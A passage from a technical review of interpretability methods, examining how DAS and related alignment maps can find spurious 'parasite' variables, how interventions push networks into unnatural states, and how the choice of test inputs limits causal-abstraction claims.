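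In the two-dimensional example, M is 2, δ_t is 1 and δ_d is just under 1, so λ has to be at least slightly more than 1.5, and the map above uses λ = 2. If two feminine subjects differed by 0.6 in gender, swapping them would move number by 1.2. That is more than the gap of 1, so the proof's guarantee would no longer hold for this λ.

However, the theorem's three assumptions are not quite enough. The table shows all four pairings in the example, with the same linear map.

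| Base | Source | Patched state | Network's verb | Algorithm's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | Masculine | (−1, −2) | singular | singular |
| Masculine | Feminine | (1, 2) | plural | plural |
| Feminine | Masculine | (−1, −6) | singular | singular |
| Feminine | Feminine | (1, −2) | singular | plural |

The last pairing fails because swapping between identical inputs changes nothing, and the network doesn't produce a plural verb after "woman". For swaps within a class, the proof shows only that the output stays the same. This matches the prediction only if the network already solves the task, which the theorem doesn't list as an assumption.

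Adding the assumption narrows the theorem. If the network solves the task and each of its states lies beyond one of the two steering thresholds, then t separates the inputs correctly. One direction would then both carry the variable and control the output, as one would expect of a genuine feature. The parasitic map would be a bad description of the network, but a good one would also exist. Networks whose ordinary states lie between the thresholds are more worrying, because they get the right answer by other means and t controls the output only when a patch pushes the state further than usual. For these networks, one also has to assume that small pushes don't change the answer. This seems reasonable, and the addition experiment below appears to be such a case.

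A second theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions. Since a rotation can't amplify, δ_d has to exceed M + δ_t, and the spreads along d and t must together be less than twice the gap. The example would meet these conditions if its gender values were −4 and 4 instead of −1 and 1. Patching along the 45-degree direction would then add 4 to number, bringing it to 2 and making the verb plural. (The printed proof subtracts t from d to get the patched direction, which pushes the state to the wrong side; the two should be added.) The restriction to rotations therefore protects against a parasite only when the separation between the inputs is small compared with the push needed to change the output.

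Sutter and colleagues expect the geometric conditions to hold for many pairs of features. Their evidence is mostly indirect because it comes from training maps and checking whether they find parasites.

### How flexible the trained maps were

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used maps they call rotation-plus-linear, which rotate the whole layer, then apply an invertible linear transformation to the first two coordinates and leave the rest unchanged. The swap copies only the first coordinate. They compared these maps with ordinary DAS, using one coordinate for the variable.

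They describe this class as only marginally more expressive than rotations, but for a variable with one coordinate it is as expressive as the full class of invertible linear maps. The patch depends only on r and w. Any two directions lie in a common plane, so the rotation can align that plane with the first two coordinates, and the linear step can then produce the required r and w. In practice they allowed only stretches along two perpendicular axes, which is still enough to produce every required pair. Choosing r and w takes twice as many free parameters as choosing one rotated direction.

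Success with these maps is therefore evidence about linear maps in general, so evidence against ordinary DAS has to come from the runs that used only rotations.

### The agreement experiment

Sutter and colleagues first tried to fit the false gender algorithm to Pythia-1B, which handles both gender and number agreement well. They trained the maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 others, patching the residual stream at the last token of the subject. They scored the results by the shift in log odds, as Arora and colleagues had done in CausalGym.

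The rotation-plus-linear maps had strong effects across the layers, and rotations had weaker ones. Two further models gave different results. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best rotation scored 2.03, which multiplied the odds of the target verb by about 8, and the best rotation-plus-linear map scored 2.83, which multiplied them by about 17. In GPT-2 Medium, the best rotation scored 2.53 and the best rotation-plus-linear map 2.46, and rotations did better in 20 of the 24 layers. The rotation-plus-linear class contains every rotation, so its lower scores must come from the training.

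The GPT-2 result matters most for DAS as researchers normally use it. A single rotated direction multiplied the odds by more than 12 for a feature that English doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues mention that rotations may find parasites in this model but don't investigate it.

These scores measure a shift in the odds, which may be too small to change the answer. The training also departed from the false algorithm when both subjects were feminine. The algorithm's output in that case is a plural verb, but the training target was no change in the odds. The same pairing failed in the two-dimensional example.

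A researcher who tested the gender algorithm on ordinary sentences would reject it before learning any map, because the model writes "is" after "woman". Sutter and colleagues accept that the task is artificial and say it is benign that this feature exists, since nobody would propose it. They consider parasites a problem when these are mistaken for a variable that researchers find plausible, and they took their example of such a mistake from a benchmark.

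### Carrying the one

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) sets up a standard comparison of interpretability methods, with fixed pairs of inputs and a private test set. One of its tasks is adding two numbers of up to two digits each. The proposed algorithm adds the ones digits and the tens digits separately and has a carry variable, which is 1 if the ones digits add up to more than 9. For example, 17 + 25 has a carry of 1 and 30 + 47 has a carry of 0. Copying the carry from the second sum into the first should change the first answer from 42 to 32.

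DAS had the best result of the baseline methods for Llama 3.1 8B, but it was unconvincing. Mueller and colleagues report an IIA of 54 per cent on average over layers and 65 per cent in the best layer. On a multiple-choice science task, DAS reached 99 per cent in the same model for the variable that holds the answer.

A follow-up competition brought no improvement on the carry. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a variant of DAS that passes the rotated coordinates through a non-linear function, tanh, during training. This variant also reached 65 per cent on the carry in its best layer, but on another task it raised the best score for a city's country variable from 64 to 79. Arad and colleagues ask for more controls to check that flexible maps isolate a variable in the model and don't learn it themselves.

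Sutter and colleagues aligned the carry variable with high accuracy using a rotation-plus-linear map, with the best result at layer 20. They used the benchmark's setting, with 34,400 training pairs and 1,000 test items, and included only sums the model gets right. Anyone who expected to find a carry could easily have taken this as a success and concluded that the earlier maps were slightly too rigid.

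They then had the swap copy the carry as before, but changed how much the carry was supposed to add to the sum. In one example, the base is 27 + 64 = 91, which has a carry of 1, and the source is 18 + 11, which has none. Removing the carry should normally change 91 to 81. In a control version, the same swap should change it to 84, as if the carry added 7 instead of 10. They tested every amount from 1 to 9, and in each case the map made the model produce the predicted number at least 96.6 per cent of the time.

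This is the best evidence in the paper. No sensible method of addition has a carry worth 7, so at least nine false variables pass the test. The model solves the task, so checking its ordinary accuracy would not reveal the problem, although it does for the gender algorithm.

The control shows that high accuracy with these maps is very weak evidence for a carry. Sutter and colleagues take it to suggest that the variable worth 10 is parasitic too, but that doesn't quite follow. A model might have a genuine carry worth 10 as well as directions that add other amounts, and a flexible map could connect those directions to the carry.

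### Moving prompts around the plane

Sutter and colleagues plotted "intervention landscapes" to find out what the learned maps were doing. A rotation-plus-linear map picks out a plane in the layer's activation space. For each point in a grid on that plane, they took a random test prompt, moved its activations to the point and recorded how the output changed. They measured the difference between the new and old answers for addition, and the change in the log-probabilities of singular and plural verbs for agreement.

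In the addition landscape, sums with and without a carry form two separate groups along one diagonal. Both groups lie in a region where the answer doesn't change. Answers that are 10 too high or 10 too low appear only when the patch moves a prompt along the other diagonal, away from both groups. The gender landscape has the same layout, with singular and plural verbs in place of the two wrong answers.

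For comparison, they trained a map on real grammatical number agreement in Pythia-1B. In the best layer, its log-odds score was 4.3, which means it multiplied the odds by about 74. Here the singular prompts lay in the region that produces singular verbs and the plural prompts in the region that produces plural verbs, so a single direction could both separate the prompts and steer the verb.

Sutter and colleagues treat perpendicular directions as a sign of parasitism. The angle alone is poor evidence, because they plot the plane in the map's own coordinates and a linear map can change the angle between two directions. The output region each prompt lies in is a more reliable sign, because a linear map doesn't change it.

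Another way to tell a genuine feature from a parasite is to copy both coordinates of the plane from source to base. This should change the output if the feature is genuine, because the base moves to where the source normally lies, but should have no effect if it is a parasite. In the two-dimensional example, copying both coordinates turns (−1, −2) into (1, −2), which still produces a singular verb. The addition landscape implies the same result for Llama, since moving a sum without a carry to where the sums with a carry lie leaves the model's answer unchanged.

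A real carry feature could fail this test if the model stores copies of it elsewhere in the layer. The copies would keep the answer unchanged after an ordinary swap, while a larger change along the steering direction could still alter it. The same difficulty arose with the attention heads in indirect object identification.

The comparison with real agreement is also limited. All the subjects in the gender task were singular, so every prompt would have started on the singular side whatever map the training found. The comparison shows that the landscape can distinguish a task the model performs from one it doesn't, but it doesn't test the harder distinction between a true and a false variable in a task the model performs.

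### Removing the plane

As another test of whether Llama uses the plane, Sutter and colleagues removed the plane's two dimensions from the residual stream at layer 20 and had the model complete its sums.

| What they removed | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| The plane found by the map | 98.8% |
| A random plane (10 trials) | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

The model barely relies on the plane. The drop of 0.3 points is somewhat larger than the variation among random planes, which isn't surprising if one direction in the plane can steer the answer. But the drop is far smaller than one would expect if the model relied on the plane to compute whether to add ten.

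As Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, earlier research found that language models can compensate for parts that an experimenter removes. A small drop is therefore strong but not conclusive evidence that the model doesn't use the plane. Redundant copies of the carry would also keep the drop small. The model may also have already used the carry by layer 20, so that only a leftover remains there. In that case the feature would be parasitic at this layer, although the model does carry the one earlier.

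The same ablation on the real agreement feature in Pythia would have helped interpret the addition result. If removing the feature's plane also hardly affected the choice of verb, the addition result would mean much less. An ablation is impossible for the gender task because the model doesn't perform that task.

### When two directions count as unrelated

A parasite feature's discriminative and steering directions must be causally independent, but Sutter and colleagues define this independence only informally. They give two conditions that they consider sufficient in general. The first is that the directions concern unrelated properties of the training data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number. The second is that moving along the discriminative direction does not affect where the steering direction changes the output.

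For gender and verbs, the first condition is enough to decide whether a feature is parasitic without looking inside the model. It isn't enough for addition, because a carry is supposed to change the tens digit. The evidence there comes from the landscape and the ablation, which don't fully rule out a real carry with several copies. Sutter and colleagues also note that a model may process related properties independently, and that two directions may affect each other while another mechanism cancels the effect. A researcher therefore needs to know a good deal about how a network works before calling a feature parasitic, so the definition is of little use for automatically screening alignments.

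Sutter and colleagues tested Llama on a task it can do, judging the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding." They trained a map to make the judgement depend on an unrelated property, the noun's category, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. Copying this variable from a sentence about breakfast into one about a concert should then make "negative" more likely, even though both sentences praise their subjects. At layer 22, such swaps multiplied the odds of the target word by about 37.

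None of the nouns and adjectives in the test sentences appeared in the training sentences. Testing on new names had exposed the non-linear maps fitted to a random network in indirect object identification, but testing on new words did not expose this false feature. The map connects two properties that the model itself represents in a general way, so the false feature generalises along with them. Changing the form of the prompt, as Wu and colleagues did with Alpaca, might be a harder test, but the sentiment experiment uses one sentence pattern throughout.

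However, the sentiment feature was an imperfect fit. Swaps between two nouns of the same kind also shifted the odds by a factor of about 4, toward the label assigned to that kind of noun. These swaps should have had no effect, because the variable already had the right value. Reporting within-class swaps separately, as Sutter and colleagues do here, can reveal side effects that an overall average would hide.

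The paper seems to have no published reply or independent replication so far. Sutter and colleagues would let researchers use more expressive maps on difficult tasks and then check each apparent causal pathway for parasitism. They don't recommend going back to rotations, because networks may well encode some variables in ways that rotations miss. They also point out that finding a parasite doesn't refute the proposed algorithm, since Llama may still represent the carry non-linearly.

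## Interventions that produce unnatural internal states

In the addition experiment with Llama, the answer changed only after a patch moved a sum away from both groups of ordinary sums. Treating such a change as evidence about how the model adds assumes that the model could reach the patched state by itself. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant, Simon Jerome Han, Alexa Tartaglini and Christopher Potts find that researchers often rely on this assumption without testing it. Some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. One of these critics, Potts, helped develop DAS.

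They call a patched state divergent if it lies outside the states that ordinary inputs of the intended class produce.

### How a swap leaves the natural states

Suppose a layer has two activations, and the natural states of one class fill a disc with centre c and radius r. The source is at c + (r, 0) and the base at c + (0, r), both on the edge of the disc. Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives c + (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

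$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}.$$

The patched state is 41 per cent further out than any natural one, although both of its coordinates are natural.

That is the worst case for a disc. If the natural states filled the disc evenly and the experimenter picked pairs at random, only about 9.5 per cent of swaps would land outside it. If the states lay only on the disc's edge, almost every swap would land off that edge.

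Grant and colleagues also prove a more general result: coordinate swaps always stay within a set of states only if the set is a product, meaning that every value of one coordinate occurs with every combination of values of the others. Among convex sets, which have no dents or gaps, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes qualify. Rotating the coordinates first, as DAS does, can't help with a disc, because a disc has the same shape in every orientation.

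A set of states with gaps can still be a product, as in the hand-built equality network, where each pair of objects has its own neurons. Copying Y2 from (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle) into (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) gives exactly the state that the input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, triangle) produces. Every swap of Y1 or Y2 gives a natural state here, but a trained network need not keep its variables separate in this way.

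### Divergence in language models

To see how often interventions produce unnatural internal states in practice, Grant and colleagues measured three kinds. The first, mean-difference patching, adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation. They replicated a version that Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt used to study how language models track which attribute belongs to which entity. The second used a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs an activation from a large set of features, few of which are active at once. The third was Boundless DAS, in Wu and colleagues' price-range task.

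| Intervention | Model | Sample | Natural counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference patching | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average over layers | 100 contexts, 4 token positions | a state where the swapped link occurs naturally |
| Sparse autoencoder | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer 25 | 2,000 activations | the activation before reconstruction |
| Boundless DAS | the 7B model from the price task | 1,000 activations | a state with the values the swap should produce |

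Their main metric is the earth mover's distance (EMD), roughly the smallest average distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into another. Their baseline was the EMD between ordinary activations and the natural counterparts in the last column. All three interventions had a higher EMD than their baselines. They also used seven other metrics, including the distance to the nearest natural state, the estimated density of natural states at the patched point, and the distance to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural states.

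These comparisons show that the states differ, but not whether the difference matters. EMD weights shifts in all directions equally, including directions that later layers ignore. The autoencoder also doesn't swap anything, so its divergence is just reconstruction error.

The autoencoder's reconstruction error is substantial, however. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, used the Fréchet distance to compare the means and spreads of real and reconstructed activations. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the distance was 6.91, compared with 2.60 between two samples of real activations. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama, the corresponding distances were 1.99 and 0.22. Replacing the 8B model's activations with reconstructions also made its predictions worse, though this may be because the autoencoder loses information, not because the states are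 unnatural.

### When divergence is harmless

The simplest harmless case is a change in a matrix's null space. In a talk on the paper, Grant and colleagues add (1, 1) to the input of a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (2, −2). This adds 1 − 1 to the first output and 2 − 2 to the second, so neither changes.

They extend the idea from one matrix to any later computation ψ. The behavioural null space for a set of states X contains every vector v for which

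$$\psi(x+v) = \psi(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in X.$$

Divergence can also be harmless when two variables are correlated. Suppose a network's decision depends only on whether coordinate b is positive, and b is about 1 for short sentences and 4 for long ones, while coordinate a encodes the length. Copying b from a short sentence into a long one creates a combination of a and b that no sentence produces. The decision stays the same because b is still positive, so the intervention does not mislead a researcher who only wants to know which coordinate controls the decision.

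### A decision through an unused unit

Divergence is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, which is Grant and colleagues' term for a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural states but affects the output under the intervention. The dormant directions in Makelov and colleagues' illusion are one example, and Grant and colleagues build a small network to show another.

The layer's state has four numbers, h₁ to h₄, which feed three units:

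$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$

$$u_2 = \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5)$$

$$u_3 = \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The score is the sum of the three units, and the network outputs class A when this sum is above zero. Each class has two natural states, which average to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for B, so the mean-difference patch from B to A adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | h₁ to h₄ | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
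|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first case | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second case | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the decision from B to A, as intended. But the first patch does so entirely through the third unit, which is zero in every natural state. A researcher who followed the effect downstream would conclude that the third unit helps the network recognise class A, which it never does on ordinary inputs.

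Grant and colleagues suggest checking which units a patch activates. This would detect the first patch but not the second, which activates only the first unit, as a natural A does. The second patch is still unnatural, since the first unit is positive only because h₄ = 0.5, and h₄ is zero for both natural A states.

They also move the patched state to the nearest point between the two natural A states, find that the network no longer chooses A, and take this to confirm that the divergence caused the original effect. The example doesn't support that conclusion well, because the nearest point is the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which has a score of zero. At every other point on the line, the network would choose A. The midpoint is also the average of the two A states, so even the average of a class's natural states may be unnatural for the network.

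### Changes that the test does not sample

A patch may pass every test in one set of contexts and fail in another. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change and extend the same network to demonstrate it. A number k represents the context, and there is now a third class, C. The network chooses the class with the highest score, and A wins ties:

$$A = u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3, \qquad B = 0.25, \qquad C = u_3 + k - 1.$$

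For natural states, u₃ is zero, so C can win only if k is above 1.25. After the first patch, u₃ is 0.5. A and B both score 0.25 and C scores k − 0.5, so the network chooses A if k is below 0.75 and C if k is above 0.75. An experimenter who tested only contexts with k below 0.75 would record a perfect result. But when k is between 0.75 and 1.25, the patch makes the network choose C, which it would never choose in those contexts on natural states. Ruling this out completely would require testing every context, which Grant and colleagues consider infeasible.

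Another of their examples involves two activations that normally cancel, the possibility that Makelov and colleagues could not exclude in GPT-2. The output is

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac12 h_3 + \tfrac12 h_4,$$

and h₁ equals h₂ on every input. The base (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Copying only h₂ gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and an output of −1, exactly the source's answer, although the natural decision depends only on h₃ and h₄. Grant and colleagues think that such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

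All of these networks are synthetic, and the experiments on real models measure divergence but not how often it leads to a wrong explanation. Steering experiments offer some evidence that divergence can at least distort a real model's output. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) moved a language model's activations between states that represent different means of a distribution. Moving them in a straight line produced predictions far from any distribution with the intended spread, while following a curve fitted through natural states kept the predictions much closer to the target. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) likewise replaces the straight line with a path along a surface fitted to natural activations.

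### Why the harm depends on the claim

In their talk, Grant and colleagues distinguish the claim to have found *a* pathway that does X from the claim to have found *the* pathway that does X. Activating the third unit makes the patched network choose A, which supports the first claim but not the second. The first may be enough for someone who wants to steer a model, but causal abstraction normally aims at something closer to the second, because the algorithm is meant to describe what the network does without intervention.

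Whether a null-space change is harmless also depends on the claim being tested. In the matrix example, adding (1, 1) leaves both outputs unchanged but alters all four products inside the multiplication. The change is therefore harmless if the claim is about the layer's output, but harmful if it is about what an individual weight contributes. A researcher may even add such a vector on purpose to check that the later computation ignores it. Grant and colleagues therefore doubt that anyone could list every harmless divergence independently of a particular claim.

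They do offer a procedure for researchers who count a change as harmless only if it lies in the behavioural null space. It fits a flat surface through the natural states nearest to the patched one and takes the part of the patched state that lies off this surface. It then adds that part to a range of natural states and checks whether the output changes. With the line through the two A states as the surface, the procedure would flag both patches in the small network, because the part off the line is a change in h₄, and adding it to a natural A state changes the score. The procedure can still miss dormant changes if they affect the output only in states it doesn't try.

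*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, automates a cruder version. It fits a Gaussian distribution to each component's natural activations and flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for the natural spread in each direction, is above 2. It labels a flagged patch pernicious if the patch's effect is at least a tenth of the original difference, and harmless otherwise.

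Both thresholds are doubtful. For a Gaussian with 4,096 dimensions, an ordinary activation typically has a distance of 64, so a limit of 2 would flag nearly everything unless the library rescales the distance. A successful swap of a genuine variable should have a large effect, so the second threshold would label it pernicious whenever it was also divergent. According to the library's documentation, Grant and colleagues showed that a non-trivial fraction of large patch effects are spurious, but they did not measure such a fraction.

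### The counterfactual latent loss

Researchers can train the alignment map to produce fewer divergent states instead of sorting them afterwards. DAS rewards a map only for the right output, while the counterfactual latent (CL) loss also rewards it for patched states that resemble natural ones. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) introduced this loss for comparing two networks when an experimenter can't intervene on one of them, as is often the case with a brain. The states that network produces naturally can then serve as the training target.

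Applied to DAS, it works as follows.

1. For a given base and source, the researcher uses the algorithm to work out which values its variables should have after the swap.
2. They find one or more ordinary inputs on which the variables have those values, and record the network's states.
3. They average these states to get the target, h_CL.
4. They compare the patched state h* with the target:

$$L_{\mathrm{CL}} = \tfrac12\lVert h^{*}-h_{\mathrm{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\,\frac{h^{*}\cdot h_{\mathrm{CL}}}{\lVert h^{*}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\mathrm{CL}}\rVert}.$$

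5. They multiply this by a weight ε, add it to the usual DAS loss and train the map on the total.

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. The target has the right values of the variables, so matching it is more demanding than matching any natural state. This matters for parasite features, which may land in states the network visits, but on different inputs.

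In the price task with the 7B model, small values of ε reduced EMD without lowering IIA. Grant and colleagues think IIA may even have improved slightly. Two maps can therefore have the same IIA but put the network in noticeably different states. The researchers did not test whether the less divergent map explained the network more faithfully or transferred better to new prompts.

The loss also required generating a new input for every swap, because prices vary continuously and few inputs in the original dataset had exactly the right values.

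The synthetic tests used a modified loss that compared only the coordinates that stand for variables, without the ordinary DAS loss. The data had ten classes on a grid, with two values along one axis and five along the other, plus noise and 16 irrelevant dimensions. (The printed noise covariance of 0.2 is impossible with variances of 0.01, and may have been meant as a correlation.) A small network learned to recognise the classes, and the alignment maps were evaluated on classes they had not been trained on.

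| Training loss for the map | EMD along the two meaningful axes | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| DAS, outputs only | 0.032 ± 0.003 | 0.997 ± 0.001 |
| Modified CL loss only | 0.007 ± 0.001 | 0.9988 ± 0.0005 |

The counterfactual latent (CL) loss reduced divergence by more than three quarters, but interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) rose by only about 0.2 points, so IIA is barely sensitive to divergence in this task.

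In a harder test, Grant and colleagues split eight of the classes into a tightly spaced group and a widely spaced one, then trained a map on one group and tested it on the other. The CL loss did better than the DAS loss. Over 30 training runs, each 0.1 increase in EMD was associated with a drop of about 3.4 points in IIA, and EMD accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in IIA. Those runs combine three training losses and two groups of classes, and the regression's errors are strongly skewed, so a few poor runs may account for much of the relationship. This is the paper's best evidence that reducing divergence has a practical benefit, but it comes from an 18-dimensional simulation.

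Grant and colleagues describe the loss as a first step. It penalises harmless and pernicious divergence alike, and a patched state closer to its target can still activate a hidden pathway. Averaging can also produce an unsuitable target. In the network with classes A and B, the target for class A would be the average of the two A states, which the network doesn't classify as A. The researchers avoided this problem in the price task by generating an exact match for each swap.

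Another remedy is to correct the state after the intervention. Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model on a billion activations. They add noise to an altered activation, and the diffusion model removes it step by step, bringing the activation closer to natural ones. This made text generated with steering more fluent at the same steering strength. They didn't apply the method to interchange interventions, where the correction might also undo part of the swap.

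### Whether an intervention has to stay natural

The main reply to this criticism is that an intervention is supposed to go outside the natural distribution. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) gives the example of whether more storks would raise a country's birth rate. When stork numbers and birth rates rise and fall together, observation alone can't answer this. One would have to change the number of storks without changing anything else, which may create a combination that no country has ever had.

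The definition of an intervention does not require the resulting internal state to be natural, meaning one that some input produces. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition by setting the first hidden value of the "p and q" network to 1.34. No input produces that value, but it is still correct to say that this intervention changes the network's output for (0, 1) to True.

Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues that interchange interventions operate on natural states "by construction". The base and source states used in a swap are natural, but the resulting state need not be. In the toy network they were discussing, even the patch that Makelov and colleagues consider correct gives a state that no input produces, so an unnatural state doesn't make an explanation false.

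The reply is right that divergence alone can't refute an explanation, but the strength of this defense depends on whether the swap had to create a new combination of values. In the hierarchical equality task, the two pairs of objects vary independently, so every combination of Y1 and Y2 occurs on some input. A swap can replace one of the base's values, keep the other, and still produce a natural state, as in the hand-built network. If the patched state is unnatural in such a task, the alignment map or the layer's geometry is responsible, and comparing the patched state with the natural state for the same values is a fair test.

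Some variables can't vary independently. In two-digit addition, for example, the ones digits determine the carry. If a layer represents both the digits and the carry, removing the carry from 27 + 64 while keeping the ones digits 7 and 4 creates a state that no sum produces, however accurately the map identifies these variables in the layer. The CL loss could take its target only from sums with different ones digits, so it would push the map towards changing the digits along with the carry. Requiring natural states in this case would rule out the intervention that tests whether the model uses the carry or recomputes it from the digits.

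Allowing it means the later layers may process this state in a way they never process ordinary ones, as the third unit did in the small network. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence outside the null space and repeating the intervention in different contexts. For a variable like the carry, a researcher would also want to know whether the units that transmit the effect are active on ordinary sums.

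## The inputs on which an explanation is tested

In arithmetic, the carry always depends on the digits, but more often two variables are correlated only because of the inputs the researcher chose. In short sentences such as "The keys are here", the subject is always the noun nearest to the verb, so an algorithm that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun gives the same answers as one that makes it agree with the subject. A test can distinguish the two algorithms only if it includes sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are here", where the nearest noun is "cabinet" but the subject is "keys".

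In practice, researchers use input-restricted abstraction, so a verdict of causal abstraction is always relative to a set of inputs. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* calls its version interchange abstraction and allows the test to be run on just a subset of the network's inputs. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) raises a similar problem for abstractions learned from data. How well they generalise depends on the distribution they were learned on, and covering every environment would require data from infinitely many environments.

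### Two inputs that are always equal

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents this dependence as an objection to the theory. Its example has five variables, each 0 or 1. X1 and X2 are the inputs, X3 copies X1, X4 copies X2, and the output X5 copies X3, so only X1 affects the output.

The proposed abstraction is a chain in which Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2. The translation τ sets Y1 to X2, Y2 to X3 and Y3 to X5, so according to the abstraction, the second input determines the output. The post allows only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), and only interventions on the middle variable.

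| Input | Intervention | X1 to X5 | Translated into Y1 to Y3 | Abstraction's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0, 0) | set X3 and Y2 to 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | none | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | set X3 and Y2 to 0 | (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 0), not allowed | none | (1, 0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

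The first four rows match, and setting the middle variable to the value it already has changes nothing, so the abstraction passes. On (1, 0), the abstraction predicts 0, but the model outputs 1.

The mistake is in the link from X2 to X3, which none of the allowed interventions tests. Setting X2 alone to 1 on the input (0, 0) would expose it, because the output would stay at 0 where the abstraction predicts 1. But this creates the combination (0, 1), which no allowed input produces, so a researcher who insisted on natural states would have to reject the one intervention that reveals the error. The post also allows X1 and X2 to be treated as a single node, which rules out setting X2 alone. A similar mistake about the middle variable would be detected. If Y2 stood for X4 instead of X3, setting it would never change the output, and the abstraction would fail.

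The puzzle remains even if the translation τ keeps X1. Sutter and colleagues study networks and algorithms that share the same inputs, and therefore put an extra constraint on τ. Suppose the algorithm receives both inputs, its variable Y2 copies the second, and Y2 is aligned with X3. With (0, 0) and (1, 1) as bases and sources, all four pairings match and the IIA is 1.00.

### Whether a condition is enough

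The first comment under the post asks whether causal models don't always need assumptions about their inputs. For any abstraction that holds on n inputs, the commenter argues, one can build another model that behaves the same on those inputs and differently on one more. The post's author agrees and gives a simpler version. If M is the original model and the inputs are numbered, let

$$M^{+}(j) = \begin{cases} M(j) & \text{if } j \le n,\\ x & \text{if } j = n+1,\end{cases}$$

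where x is any output that the abstraction doesn't predict for input n + 1. The abstraction fits both models on the first n inputs and fails for M⁺ on the next.

The author is not surprised by this, and says that interpretability researchers should think more about which assumptions would make their methods reasonable. (The non-linear maps that failed on unseen names in a random language model are a practical example.) The puzzle is instead meant to show that the abstraction misdescribes the mechanism even on (0, 0) and (1, 1), where all its predictions are right.

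Another comment argues that an account of a network's typical behaviour shouldn't have to cover every input, because networks sometimes learn mechanisms that work for nearly all inputs but fail on specially constructed ones. The account should instead state the condition under which it holds, which here would be "x1 = x2". The author replies that this condition is enough for correct predictions but doesn't make the abstraction a good explanation of the mechanism.

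The author is right about the mechanism. X3 copies X1 on the input (0, 0) just as it does on (1, 0), and adding a condition to the abstraction doesn't change which variable X3 copies. With the condition, an explanation based on X1 and one based on X2 both pass the test, so it gives no reason to prefer either. The commenter's version is still good enough for someone who only wants to predict the output and can check that the condition holds.

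The author also believes that the puzzle has no easy fix and reflects a fundamental limitation of causal abstraction. That may be true of the definition, but it seems too strong as an objection to the practice, because a single run on (1, 0) resolves the puzzle, and a neural network will process inputs that the experimenter left out. The difficulty is knowing which inputs to add, and for a variable like the carry, no added input would help.

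Carlsbergfondet's *Mathematical theory of AI reasoning* (2026) describes a grant from the Danish foundation to Frederik Hytting Jørgensen for work on this gap between fit and prediction. The project combines causal abstraction with statistical learning theory. It aims to prove when an interpretation helps to predict a system's behaviour in new situations, by limiting how complex the interpretation may be. However, standard guarantees of this kind cover only new inputs from the same distribution as the tested ones. If the two inputs are always equal in that distribution, the guarantees do not cover (1, 0).

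### Explanations that fit some inputs

In real networks, an explanation usually fails on some of the chosen inputs too. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) point out that when 70 per cent of the swaps succeed for an alignment, this could mean that the analysis is mostly right or that the algorithm is a completely misleading account of the network. Earlier work looked for the largest set of inputs on which every swap succeeds, but Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid because a single failure disqualifies a set.

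They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it learned to do perfectly. Then they used DAS, with 256-dimensional subspaces, to find out how much of the sum each layer had computed. They could locate each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, the algorithms that had added two of the numbers, or none, all fitted partly.

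One algorithm scored perfectly in every layer. Its only intermediate variable is the sum of all three numbers, so it predicts that a swap will produce the source input's answer. Swapping a subspace that carries everything relevant about the source will produce that answer whether or not the network has added any numbers yet. Pîslar and colleagues call this algorithm the trivial model because it is always accurate but treats the network as a black box.

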